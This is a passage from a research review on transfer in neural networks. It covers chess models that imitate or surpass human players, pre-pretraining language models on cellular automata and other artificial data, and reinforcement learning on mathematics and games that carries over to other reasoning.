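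In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten copies of Karvonen's larger network, each on the games of one grandmaster. By comparing the probabilities the copies gave to games held back from training, they could identify the right grandmaster in nine of ten cases. The matching copy's advantage was largest in the opening but continued into the endgame. The gains in predicting exact moves were small. On average, each copy predicted its own grandmaster's move 48.3% of the time, compared with 46.3% for the original network and 46.6% for copies trained on the other grandmasters.

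These experiments show that moves carry information about who played them and that a network can learn it when training singles out individual players. They don't test whether a network trained only to predict moves in games by many people learns to tell those people apart.

### Playing better than the training data

A network that averages over many players can play better than any of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks of about 50 million parameters to predict moves in Lichess games by players rated up to a set limit. The networks with limits of 1000 and 1300 reached ratings of roughly 1450 to 1500. A player rated 1450 should score about 93% against one rated 1000. A third network, with a limit of 1500, did not exceed it.

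A network trained to predict human moves can play better than the people it learned from because different people make different mistakes. Suppose three players each find the best move 40% of the time, and each has a different favourite blunder that they play otherwise. A network that perfectly predicts their combined moves gives the best move a probability of 40% and each blunder 20%. If it chooses moves with those probabilities, it plays the best move 40% of the time, as the players do, but if it always chooses the most probable move, it plays the best move every time.

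Temperature controls how strongly the network favours its most probable moves. At temperature *T*, each probability *p* becomes *p*^(1/*T*), rescaled so that the total is 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the chance of the best move in the example is 0.16 / (0.16 + 3 × 0.04), or about 57%, and near 0 it is almost 100%. Zhang and colleagues prove that, if every player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position, a network that reproduces the players' average at a temperature of 1 can't beat the best player. Their chess networks likewise exceeded their limits only at low temperatures, and did best at 0.001.

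The benefit was concentrated in a few positions. For the network with a limit of 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, by an average of only 2.15 percentage points per position, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that a weak player often plays reasonably until one serious mistake decides the game. At the lower temperature, the network also chose Stockfish's preferred move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%.

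Averaging can't remove a mistake that everyone makes. If the three players shared the same blunder, the network would give it a probability of 60% and would play it every time at a low temperature. Zhang and colleagues think a lack of diversity explains why the third network failed. They found that people's moves varied less as the rating limit rose from 1000 to 1300 and 1500, but they could measure this only in common positions, mostly in openings and endgames.

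The network's ability may also have limited how well it played. The networks with rating limits of 1000 and 1300 were about equally strong, and Karvonen's network of the same size played below the average rating of 1690 in its data. The copies that Frisoni and colleagues fine-tuned on grandmasters were much weaker than the people they imitated. The best scored about 66% against the weakest Stockfish, or 76% when the program prevented illegal moves. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train larger networks on the games up to 1500, or keep the rating limit fixed and vary the diversity of the games.

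Abreu and colleagues varied diversity directly in a simpler experiment. They invented a set of facts, created simulated experts who each got most of them wrong in different ways, and fine-tuned the small language model GPT-2 on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who each got only 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. At a temperature of 1, it did about as well as a single expert.

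They also describe how a model can succeed when most experts share a mistake. If people write mainly about what they know, the correct answer can be the most common one in the training data even though most people would get it wrong. The model can then combine the knowledge of many specialists.

In chess, the tendency to imitate the players can work against these gains. A network that treats the game so far as evidence of weak play will give more probability to weak moves, as Karvonen's seemed to do when games began with random moves. Choosing the most probable move removes occasional errors, but not errors typical of players at the level the network expects. Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors from human play does not show that a model can find solutions that human experts can't.

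## Can data without words improve a language model?

Training a language model first on artificial sequences that contain no words can help it learn ordinary text faster. The benefit is clearest when the model has little text to learn from, and researchers dispute how much of it remains when the baseline is well tuned. Unlike the work on Othello and chess, these experiments test for transfer between very different domains.

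In pre-pretraining, a model with random weights trains briefly on artificial data, such as strings of brackets or a changing grid of digits, before ordinary pretraining on text. Artificial data avoids a problem with the experiments on code, which contains English in its comments and names. A grid of digits contains no English, so any benefit must come from something more abstract.

### Music, brackets and text

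In 2020, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky became the first to show that training on music or code could prepare a model for natural language, according to Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*. In 2021, Lu and colleagues did the reverse, reusing models trained on text for other kinds of data, including images and proteins. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, cite this as evidence that networks learn general computations that carry over between domains.

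Other researchers used formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. A Dyck language contains every string of brackets in which each opening bracket has a matching closing one, such as "([()][])". To predict the next closing bracket, a model must remember which brackets are still open. In a shuffled Dyck language, pairs may also cross, as in "([)]". Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1 billion parameters first on a shuffled Dyck language with 128 kinds of bracket, then on 1.6 billion tokens of text. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* that the bracket training lowered the final loss on text by about 0.6%.

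### How a grid becomes training data

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at once, in steps. The same rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its immediate neighbours. In a neural cellular automaton, a small neural network supplies the rule. Lee and colleagues gave this network random weights and never trained it, so each new set of weights produced a new rule.

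Each grid had 12 rows and 12 columns, with opposite edges joined, and each cell held a digit from 0 to 9. The first grid was random. At each step, the rule network used the 3-by-3 block around a cell to score the ten possible digits, and the cell almost always took the highest-scoring digit.

To turn the grids into tokens, the researchers cut each one into 36 blocks of 2 by 2 cells. Each cell holds one of ten digits, so there are 10,000 possible blocks. The vocabulary has one token for each, plus markers for the start and end of a grid. For example, a block containing 3, 1, 4 and 2 becomes token 3 + (1 × 10) + (4 × 100) + (2 × 1,000) = 2,413. The researchers wrote out the blocks row by row and joined successive grids into sequences of up to 2,048 tokens, enough for 53 complete grids. The language model then learned to predict the next token, as it would with text. Since every sequence follows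 a different rule, the model has to infer the rule from the earlier grids.

Many random rules produce dull sequences in which the grid freezes or repeats. Lee and colleagues filtered these out with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program:

compression ratio = 100 × compressed size / original size

The researchers kept only sequences that compressed to more than 50% of their original size. For example, they would discard a sequence that shrinks from 10,000 bytes to 3,000, a ratio of 30%. This ratio is only a rough guide to useful complexity, because pure noise also compresses badly.

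After this stage, the researchers kept all the weights except those in the embedding and output layers. The embedding layer converts each token into a list of numbers, and the output layer converts the network's final activations into a score for every token. Both depend on the vocabulary, so the researchers reset them to random values before training the model on text. All the weights could change during pretraining.

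A model that has seen only automata therefore cannot read or write a word. Lee and colleagues found a slight overlap between automata and language when they replaced the tokens of web text with tokens from the automaton vocabulary. Early in training on automata, the model's loss on this altered text also fell a little, but it later diverged from the loss on automata. Replacing the tokens removes all meaning from the text, so the model could have used only patterns such as how tokens recur.

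### Faster learning and small gains in reasoning

Lee and colleagues mostly measured perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average loss, so lower is better. If a model gives every correct token a probability of 0.5, its loss is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

They compared a first stage of automata with four alternatives: no first stage, brackets from a Dyck language, web text from C4, and web text from FineWeb-Edu. Each first stage had 164 million tokens. The table shows the final perplexity of models with 1.6 billion parameters, averaged over four runs.

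| Main training data | No first stage | Automata | Brackets | C4 | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 14.66 | 13.82 | 14.36 | 14.69 | 14.66 |
| Mathematics | 8.11 | 7.70 | 7.91 | 8.14 | 8.16 |
| Code | 1.92 | 1.84 | 1.85 | 1.89 | 1.89 |

Training on data from automata lowered perplexity by 4% to 6%. On web text, perplexity fell from 14.66 to 13.82, which is a reduction of about 2% in the loss. The largest model had 3 billion parameters and trained on 98 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. Its final perplexity was about 6% lower than that of a baseline trained without automata, and it needed only about 62% as many tokens, including the automaton tokens, to match the baseline's final perplexity.

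In another comparison, 164 million tokens of automata beat a first stage of 1.6 billion tokens of text, even though the text-trained models also kept their embeddings. Perplexity was 5% lower than with FineWeb-Edu. Oddly, adding a first stage of text left perplexity on web text almost unchanged in these experiments, so the result does not show that a token of automaton data is more useful than ten tokens of text in ordinary training. Stern and colleagues suggest that text helped so little because earlier studies reset the optimiser, which controls the size and direction of each update, between the two stages. When they did this to a model that had text in both stages, its final loss got worse. A fairer control would train on all the text in one continuous run.

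The gains in reasoning were smaller and less consistent. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned their models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and gave them 32 attempts at each problem. Automata training raised the share of problems solved at least once from 36.6% to 37.9%. With a single attempt, the share rose from 3.8% to 4.4%. Bracket training reached 37.4% with 32 attempts, which was not statistically different from the automata result. On a selection of BigBench tasks, automata training raised the score from 25.9% to 36.5% with four attempts but did not improve it with one.

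### Attention layers and complexity

Attention layers move information between tokens, while MLP layers process each token separately. To find out which produced the benefit, Lee and colleagues reset some of the weights to random values after the automata stage, then trained on text or code as usual. Resetting the attention layers hurt performance the most. Keeping the MLP weights made performance worse on web text, perhaps because they had stored patterns peculiar to automata, and made almost no difference on code.

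Attention heads called induction heads find an earlier example of the current pattern. If a sequence contains A followed by B, and A appears again, an induction head attends to B, which helps the model predict that B will come next. Lee and colleagues tested for these heads on repeated random sequences. Models that had just finished the automata stage had 22 times as many heads that attended to the right token as networks with random weights. These heads are a plausible source of the benefit, because copying from context is useful in any kind of sequence. But ordinary text training can also produce them, and the test did not show that they caused the lower perplexity.

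The best level of complexity depended on what the model learned next. Web text benefited most from automata with compression ratios above 50%, and code from those between 30% and 40%. The ratios of the real data are similar, at 60% to 70% for web text and 32% for code. Lee and colleagues say that mathematics, which also has a ratio of 60% to 70%, favours more complex automata too, but they published the comparison of ratios only for web text and code. Two kinds of data are too few to establish a general rule, and another result doesn't fit neatly with one. Automata with only two possible cell values, which tend to be simpler, kept improving the model as the amount of data grew, while the benefit of those with 10 or 15 values levelled off.

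### Simple algorithms

Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tried a wider range of artificial data in *Procedural Pretraining*. They call it procedural data because simple algorithms generate it. In the Set task, the model reads a sequence and repeats it without duplicates, so "1 2 2" becomes "1 2". Union combines two sequences and removes duplicates, and Sort puts a sequence in order.

The researchers first tested specific skills in very small networks. One test listed 30 pairs of markers and values, then asked for the value that went with one marker. Accuracy was 11% without procedural data and 98% after training on nested brackets. When they shuffled the tokens within the best training sequences for each test, the benefit mostly disappeared, so the order of the tokens mattered. But the same bracket training also caused negative transfer, reducing accuracy on additions with the digits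 written in reverse from 76% to 36%.

Next, Jiang and colleagues trained larger models on ordinary data. After a short first stage on procedural data, models matched the baseline's loss with 55% of the web text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics. The first stage used 2.1 million tokens for text and code, and 10.4 million for mathematics. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, training on Union first lowered perplexity on web text from 28.8 to 27.3, and the model could match the baseline with 66% of the text.

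Their results on where the benefit lies partly contradict those of Lee and colleagues. Attention layers mattered most for pure code, but for natural language it was better to keep only the MLP layers. The model then needed 42% of the web text to match the baseline, compared with 55% when it kept all the layers. The two teams used different artificial data and models of different sizes, so attention layers may hold most of the benefit for automata but not for every kind of artificial data. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, mostly tested skills such as recall and sorting, which may also have made attention look more important.

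### Logical proofs

Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) argue in *Logic Before Language* that brackets and sorting are too simple to capture much of what language requires. They collected 247 patterns of logical inference, such as "if P then Q; P; therefore Q". A program built each proof by working backwards from a conclusion through these patterns. The model received the premises, the steps so far and the conclusion, and had to predict the next step. The program also renamed the symbols to make it harder for the model to rely on particular letters.

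Cheng and colleagues trained four 254-million-parameter models on about 100 billion tokens of text. Three of the models were first trained on roughly 2.5 billion tokens of logic, brackets or simple algorithms. Final perplexity was 11.18 without this first stage and 11.07 with logic, a difference of about 1%. The model that started with brackets did as well as the one that started with logic.

Logic had a larger effect on 17 tests of specific skills, including changing word forms and understanding short passages. The average score was 87.4% with logic, 80.3% with brackets, 77.3% for the baseline, which had no first stage, and 76.8% with algorithms. The model trained on logic reached 80% after 36 billion fewer tokens of text than the baseline. However, the researchers kept only tests on which at least one model with a first stage had reached 80%. This rule favours those models because it would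 remove any test that only the baseline did well on. Each result also came from a single full training run, so some of logic's ten-point lead over the baseline could be chance.

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) found little support for the idea that such gains arise because brackets or proofs teach a model something like grammar. After bracket training, the models often did better on reading, science and common-sense questions, but these gains did not consistently accompany better judgements of which sentences are grammatical. The gains came only from artificial tasks that improved the model's ability to retrieve something from far back in the text, which fits the results on induction heads and on finding the value that goes with a marker.

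### Could a better starting point explain the gain?

Training is sensitive to the size of the initial random weights, so a first stage might help merely by giving them a better scale. Lee and colleagues tested this on a model with 400 million parameters. Training on automata first lowered its perplexity on web text from 17.83, with a random start, to 16.32. Random weights that matched simple statistics of the automata-trained ones gave 17.77, and a hand-designed starting pattern for the attention layers gave 17.81. The benefit must therefore depend on more than those statistics.

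Experiments that shuffle the trained weights within each layer support the same conclusion, though less clearly for language. Shuffling keeps the weights' values but destroys their arrangement. Jiang and colleagues found that it removed almost all the benefit on most of their small algorithmic tests. But in earlier experiments by Shinnick and colleagues, shuffled weights kept part of the benefit for language modelling, so the scale of the weights may explain some of it.

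These tests check whether the automata stage does more than rescale the weights, but not whether the baseline was poorly initialised. Stern and colleagues repeated the automata experiment with its original settings and found a 5.4% reduction in perplexity, close to the published result. They then reduced the spread of the initial token embeddings from 1 to 0.02. Both models improved, but the one trained without automata improved more, which closed the gap.

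This is strong evidence that the headline figure depends on a weak baseline. Even with the best initialisation for each method, however, Stern and colleagues still found that brackets and automata helped when the model had only 50 million or 100 million tokens of text. The advantage had disappeared by 1 billion. Yamaguchi and colleagues found gains on benchmarks after far more text, but they did not vary the initialisation. Stern and colleagues did not retest the logical proofs or the Set, Sort and Union tasks, so it is unclear whether those results would hold against a better baseline.

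Training on artificial data uses computation that could otherwise go to training on text. Stern and colleagues also compared methods using the same total computation for each. Pre-pretraining never lowered the loss on text below that of a model trained only on text. Even with just 100 million tokens of text available, training on them repeatedly was better than using some of the computation on artificial data.

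The models also lost their skill at the artificial tasks once text training began. Mixing the same artificial data evenly into the text preserved that skill but did not significantly improve the models' predictions of ordinary language.

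## Does training on mathematics or games improve other reasoning?

Further training a language model on mathematics or simple games can improve its reasoning in other subjects, and reinforcement learning does this more reliably than supervised fine-tuning. The gains vary widely by subject, and training on one subject can undo progress in another. Every model in these experiments had already had broad pretraining, so some of the training may only have brought out abilities they already had.

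### Learning from checked answers

A common way to train a model on automatically checked answers is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which the model attempts each problem several times. Each attempt scores 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so the right attempts get 0.75 and the wrong ones get −0.25. The usual version also divides these results by the spread of the scores. Training then makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. If all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong, every result is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

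This method teaches the model how to present an answer, even though it provides no solutions to copy, as supervised fine-tuning does, because the program can only give credit for an answer it can find. In SimpleRL, a series of models that learned mathematics this way, a model loses points if it doesn't put its final answer in a box.

### A survey of reasoning models

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 openly available models that did well in mathematics. They gave the models four mathematics tests, four tests of other reasoning (science, programming, planning and medical examinations) and four tests that need little reasoning (questions about a passage, common sense about time, following instructions and telling true content from false).

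To compare models, they defined a transferability index:

relative gain = (new score − old score) / old score

index = 100 × (average relative gain on the other tests) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

For a model that improved in mathematics, the index is positive if its scores on the other tests also improved and negative if they got worse.

In their published comparison, all nine models trained with supervised fine-tuning had a negative index on the non-reasoning tests, from −3.1 to −166.3. Five of the six trained with reinforcement learning had a positive index, and the sixth, DAPO-Qwen-32B, scored −6.8. The methods differed less on other reasoning tests, where eight of the nine fine-tuned models and all six reinforcement learning models improved.

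The survey doesn't separate the effect of the training method from that of the starting model. All six reinforcement learning models started from base models, while seven of the nine fine-tuned models started from models that already followed instructions. A base model has more room to improve on tests of conversation and instruction following, and less room to get worse.

### One dataset, two methods

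Huan and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment, training copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning, with rewards based only on its final answers. They trained two others to imitate correct solutions by the larger Qwen3-32B, one with that model's long "thinking" included and one without. The table gives average scores, recalculated from the individual test scores because some published averages don't match them.

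| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 30.2% | 45.7% |
| Supervised, with thinking | 49.8% | 45.3% | 21.1% |
| Supervised, without thinking | 32.2% | 44.1% | 29.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 51.0% | 53.2% |

Reinforcement learning improved scores on all three groups of tests, while supervised fine-tuning greatly lowered scores on the third. Supervised fine-tuning's gains on other reasoning came mostly from the planning test, on which the untrained model scored 10.7% and every trained model scored at least 65%. On the other three reasoning tests, the average rose from 36.6% to 46.2% with reinforcement learning, but only to 37.5% with supervised fine-tuning on long solutions.

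For example, the reinforcement learning model's relative gains on the four mathematics tests were 328%, 309%, 45% and 21%, an average of 176%. On the non-reasoning tests they were 182%, 9%, 1% and 14%, an average of 52%. The index is therefore 100 × 0.516 / 1.759 = 29.3. Most of this comes from one test, which asks questions about a passage, where the score rose from 10.0% to 28.2%. Without that test the index would be 4.6, because the model improved only slightly on the other three non-reasoning tests.

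The index can also rank models misleadingly, because it divides by the gain in mathematics. The model that learned from solutions without thinking has an index of −250 on non-reasoning tests, compared with −41 for the one that learned from long solutions. The first model lost fewer points on those tests, but its index is worse because it gained so little in mathematics.

Some of the damage may be to the form of the answers. On the test of telling true content from false, the model that learned from long solutions fell from 35.7% to 2.3%, far below the score expected from guessing between two options. Poor judgement alone should not lower the score that far, so the model was probably failing to give usable answers. When Huan and colleagues asked for a short resignation email, the fine-tuned model's response contained many words typical of working through a problem, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively".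 They counted 158 tokens in it that the original model would have ranked differently, compared with 14 for the reinforcement learning model.

Supervised fine-tuning changed the model more overall. The tokens chosen by the fine-tuned model that learned without thinking were, on average, 10.6 places from their rank in the original model, compared with 0.98 for reinforcement learning. But supervised fine-tuning also used a learning rate, which controls the size of each update, 50 times as high. The rates aren't directly comparable because the two methods use different losses, but they may explain part of the difference.

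### Short and long solutions

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* that whether supervised fine-tuning on mathematics harms other reasoning depends largely on the length of the solutions.

They first fine-tuned Mistral-7B on short solutions mixed with ordinary conversations, and compared it with a version that saw only the conversations. One set of solutions was in words and the other used code. Both greatly improved school mathematics, from 40.7% to 72.4% and 67.9%. But each lowered the score on six of eight general reasoning tests, mostly by less than three points. (The paper's text counts seven and eight declines, which its own table doesn't support.)

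Training on long solutions had the opposite effect. LIMO is a version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct fine-tuned on just 817 mathematics problems, with solutions that include checks and corrections. It scored higher than the original on all six tests outside mathematics. Its score rose from 26.4% to 44.5% on ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, and from 65.4% to 73.1% on LogiQA, a logical reading test. Its answers on LogiQA also became more than five times as long.

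A second experiment separates the effect of solution length from the choice of problems. Another model, s1.1, had learned from 1,000 long solutions, mostly in mathematics. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o shorten these solutions, then fine-tuned a new model on the same questions with the shorter solutions. It scored 59.6% on LogiQA, compared with 73.9% for s1.1 and 65.4% for the original model. It did worse than the original on five of the six outside tests, all except graduate-level science. The problems were therefore not enough to produce the gains. The habit of working longer and checking the result is probably what carried over.

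These findings are more consistent with those of Huan and colleagues than they first appear. Outside mathematics, Zhou and colleagues tested LIMO only on reasoning and programming. In Huan's survey, LIMO also had a positive index on other reasoning (16.8), but a slightly negative one on tests that need little reasoning (−6.7). A habit of reasoning at length can help with a logic puzzle but get in the way of a simple request.

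Longer answers can't explain every gain. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, Qwen2.5-32B scored 63.9% on LogiQA, up from 54.8%, although its answers stayed about the same length. Its programming score rose from 79.8% to 91.4% with answers less than half as long as before. Smaller models improved less consistently. The 7-billion-parameter version gained 11.6 points in science but only 0.5 on LogiQA, and lost a point on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science.

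### From Snake to geometry

Games can also be scored automatically, and they need not include mathematics problems. *Play to Generalize* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, on two games. In Snake, two snakes compete for apples on a 10-by-10 board, and the model must name the best and worst next moves. In Rotation, the model sees two pictures of an object and must say whether it has turned by 90 or 180 degrees. The trained model is called ViGaL. The paper also compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on the same Snake data.

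| Test | Original | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with images | 47.7% | 38.0% | 49.4% |
| Counting and arithmetic with 3D blocks | 54.9% | 71.5% | 82.6% |
| Geometry | 44.8% | 32.1% | 55.0% |
| Average | 49.1% | 47.2% | 62.3% |

The gain from reinforcement learning is 12.3 points in the paper's text but 13.2 in its table. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the average by 1.9 points. Most of the gain came from scenes of 3D blocks, where spatial skills from the game could plausibly help. But other models trained on mathematical data also scored about 80% on those scenes, so the improvement isn't specific to games.

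The gain in mathematics was only 1.7 points, or 2.9 when the model trained on both games. Some of this gain may have come from the prompts rather than the games. The Snake prompts included advice that GPT-4o had written to encourage mathematical reasoning, such as calculating the distance to each apple. Without this advice, the gain in mathematics was just 0.3 points, although the gains on the other two tests remained large.

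Xie and colleagues also report that their model beat MM-Eureka, a model trained on mathematics, by 28.7 points in geometry. That comparison is weak because MM-Eureka may have had trouble with the format of one of the two geometry tests. It scored 3.8% on that test, compared with 45.6% for the original model, but 53.1% on the other. Snake helped more with coordinates and Rotation more with angles and lengths, which is better evidence that the games taught something specific.

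### Playing against itself

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models to play three text games: noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a simplified form of poker) and a negotiation game. Each model played both sides, so its opponent improved as it did. They then tested the models on six mathematics benchmarks, a set of science questions and a broad test of academic subjects. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on 25,000 game records from Qwen3-32B.

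| Starting model | Original average | Supervised | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

Self-play did best with every model, but its gains ranged from 1.4 to 10.5 points. Supervised fine-tuning also helped four of the five models, unlike in the Snake experiment. One possible reason is that the game records came from a much stronger model, so the models trained on them may have learned its way of reasoning as well as its moves.

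Liu and colleagues argue that their model learned patterns of reasoning by playing games that are also useful in mathematics. They had GPT-4.1 look for three such patterns in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions, while expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of the games and 28% of the solutions. These results are consistent with transfer, but mathematicians also work through cases, so the model could have learned to do so in pretraining.

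*STRATAGEM* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) addresses the worry that a model might win by tricks that are useless elsewhere. It uses the same three games and Qwen3-4B-Base, but GPT-4 also judges the reasoning. The training signal is

(game result − usual result for that player) × φ + 0.2 × ψ

where φ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how abstract the reasoning is, and ψ runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether it deepens and adapts during the game. A win that rests on "the king beats the queen" therefore counts for less than one that rests on comparing expected values.

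Scores rose from 10% to 20% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 67.9% to 77.9% in programming. But the AIME gain amounts to three more correct answers out of 30. The method also combines the result of the game with GPT-4's assessment of what counts as good reasoning, so not all of the benefit can be credited to the games.

Feng and colleagues ran the original SPIRAL code as a comparison and got mixed results. On AMC-23, another competition, their SPIRAL model scored 45%, down from the starting model's 50%. Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6% on the same test with the same starting model. The rerun's scores differ by multiples of 2.5 points, which implies that the test had 40 problems and the drop was two answers. Still, the two results differ enough to make the size of the original gain uncertain.

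### Which subjects help which?

Transfer between subjects is often stronger in one direction than the other. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train separate copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, each on 5,000 problems in mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. The logic problems involve knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie. The table shows how many percentage points each copy gained on each test between the first and last steps of training.

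| Training subject | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on science improved mathematics performance 81% as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics improved science performance only 33% as much as training on science did. Almost any training helped with mathematics, but performance on puzzles didn't improve much without practice on puzzles.

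These gains mostly disappear once the model also trains on the subject of the test. Yang and colleagues trained more copies of the model on two subjects, one after the other, and compared them with copies trained only on the tested subject. Each figure below is the difference in percentage points.

| Tested subject | Other subject | Other subject second | Other subject first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Science | +0.5 | −5.0 |
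| Mathematics | Logic | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| Mathematics | Puzzles | −4.0 | −3.1 |
| Science | Mathematics | −12.9 | +2.5 |
| Science | Logic | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Science | Puzzles | −0.8 | +0.7 |
| Logic | Mathematics | −2.1 | −0.3 |
| Logic | Science | −5.1 | −7.6 |
| Logic | Puzzles | 0.0 | −1.1 |
| Puzzles | Mathematics | −0.5 | −1.7 |
| Puzzles | Science | −1.1 | +1.7 |
| Puzzles | Logic | +0.3 | +0.1 |

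Sixteen of the 24 differences are negative, though nine of those are smaller than two points and could easily be due to chance. The largest is a loss of 12.9 points in science when mathematics training came second. When mathematics came first, the science score ended 2.5 points higher than with science training alone. Science training alone raised the mathematics score by 20.8 points, yet a model trained on science and then mathematics scored 5.0 points lower in mathematics than one trained only on mathematics.

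Training on several subjects together avoided some of the damage. A model trained on mathematics, science and logic scored higher than models trained on a single subject in logic (95.4% against 88.1%) and science (40.0% against 38.3%), but slightly lower in mathematics (80.4% against 82.8%).

### Did the models learn anything new?

If training mainly brings out abilities acquired in pretraining, its subject should matter little, and the gains should be largest where the model already had the ability. The mathematics results fit this well. Yang and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-4B-Base had seen so much mathematics in pretraining that reinforcement learning on almost any subject could activate its mathematical ability. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on chat prompts improved mathematics nearly as much as reinforcement learning on mathematics did. LIMO's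 gains from 817 examples are also easier to explain as a change in habits than as new knowledge.

The starting scores are further evidence of this. Early in training, Yang's models scored between 8% and 11% on four-option science questions, where guessing would score 25%. Liu and colleagues measured 30.6% for the same base model on a subset of those questions when the prompt included worked examples. The early models must often have failed to give a valid answer. Mathematics training raised the science score only to 19.6%, still below guessing, so the apparent transfer may consist entirely of learning to finish an answer properly. In mathematics, the models started at about 40% on a test where Liu and colleagues measured 73.4% without any extra training.

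SPIRAL's results also suggest that training elicits abilities the models already had, since the gains were large for the Qwen base models and small for the two models that had already been trained further. Llama gained only 2.0 points despite starting with the lowest average of the five, so a lack of room for improvement can't explain its small gain. But Llama may have known less mathematics to begin with.

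Rewards based on random labels provide a more direct test. Xie and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained this way still improved at mathematics. Random labels can't teach a model which answers are right, so the training must have strengthened something the models already did. Liu and colleagues mention the same possibility, citing Shao and colleagues (2025).

The game experiments did not reproduce this effect. When the best and worst moves in Snake were labelled at random, ViGaL's scores hardly changed in mathematics or on the block scenes, and rose by 2.7 points in geometry. In the SPIRAL experiments, performance collapsed when a model trained against an opponent that moved at random instead of against itself. Xie and colleagues suggest that the earlier results may depend on the base model and on text-only mathematics. Their own result makes it unlikely that practice with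 the answer format alone produced ViGaL's gains. It doesn't rule out elicitation, because training may need accurate rewards to select the useful habits from those a model already has.

Contaminated benchmarks could also make reasoning appear to improve when it hasn't. The problems in MATH500, which most of these studies use, come from a dataset that has been public since 2021, so a model's pretraining data may include them and their solutions. Training on puzzles might then raise the model's score by making it better at recalling those solutions. Newer problems reduce this risk. Huan and colleagues' reinforcement learning model improved from 9.3% to 38.0% on the 2025 AIME, so memorised answers are less likely to explain all of its progress in mathematics.

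The logic results are the hardest to explain as elicitation alone. Accuracy rose from 21% to 98% with logic training but never passed 33% with training on anything else, so the model needed practice on these particular problems. But reinforcement learning could only build on attempts that sometimes succeeded, so it may have made the model reliable at something it could already do occasionally.

To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could train a control model only to finish its answers in the required format, then have it and the original model attempt each problem outside mathematics or games many times. If the control matched the model trained on mathematics or games, the apparent transfer would come mostly from learning to finish answers in that format. If the original model sometimes solved the same problems, the training had probably made an existing ability more reliable.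 New ability would be the better explanation for problems that only the model trained on mathematics or games could solve, provided they were too recent to be in its pretraining data.

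## Why would training in one domain help in another?

Transfer between domains probably comes from computations that several domains need, such as copying something from earlier in a sequence. Networks probably learn latent structure because it helps them predict their data, but that doesn't explain why training in one domain would help in another. Researchers have also proposed that training on different domains changes a model's weights in similar directions, and that large models converge on a single representation of the world. Both ideas have had mixed results in tests.

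### Modelling whatever produced the data

Data often depends on something hidden, such as the position on an Othello board, a protein's fold or a chess player's skill. According to the common-cause argument, a network trained to predict such data will tend to model the hidden cause because doing so lowers its loss. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) gives a general version, in which one hidden state *z* produces every kind of observation, each through its own process *g*ᵢ:

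*x*ᵢ = *g*ᵢ(*z*)

Learning a good representation then means running *g*ᵢ in reverse, from the observations back to *z*.

If the argument is right, a network should encode hidden facts that improve its predictions and neglect those that don't. The Othello results fit both expectations. The networks encoded the board, but when fine-tuned on a new task, they relied mainly on which moves were legal, which was what their original training had rewarded.

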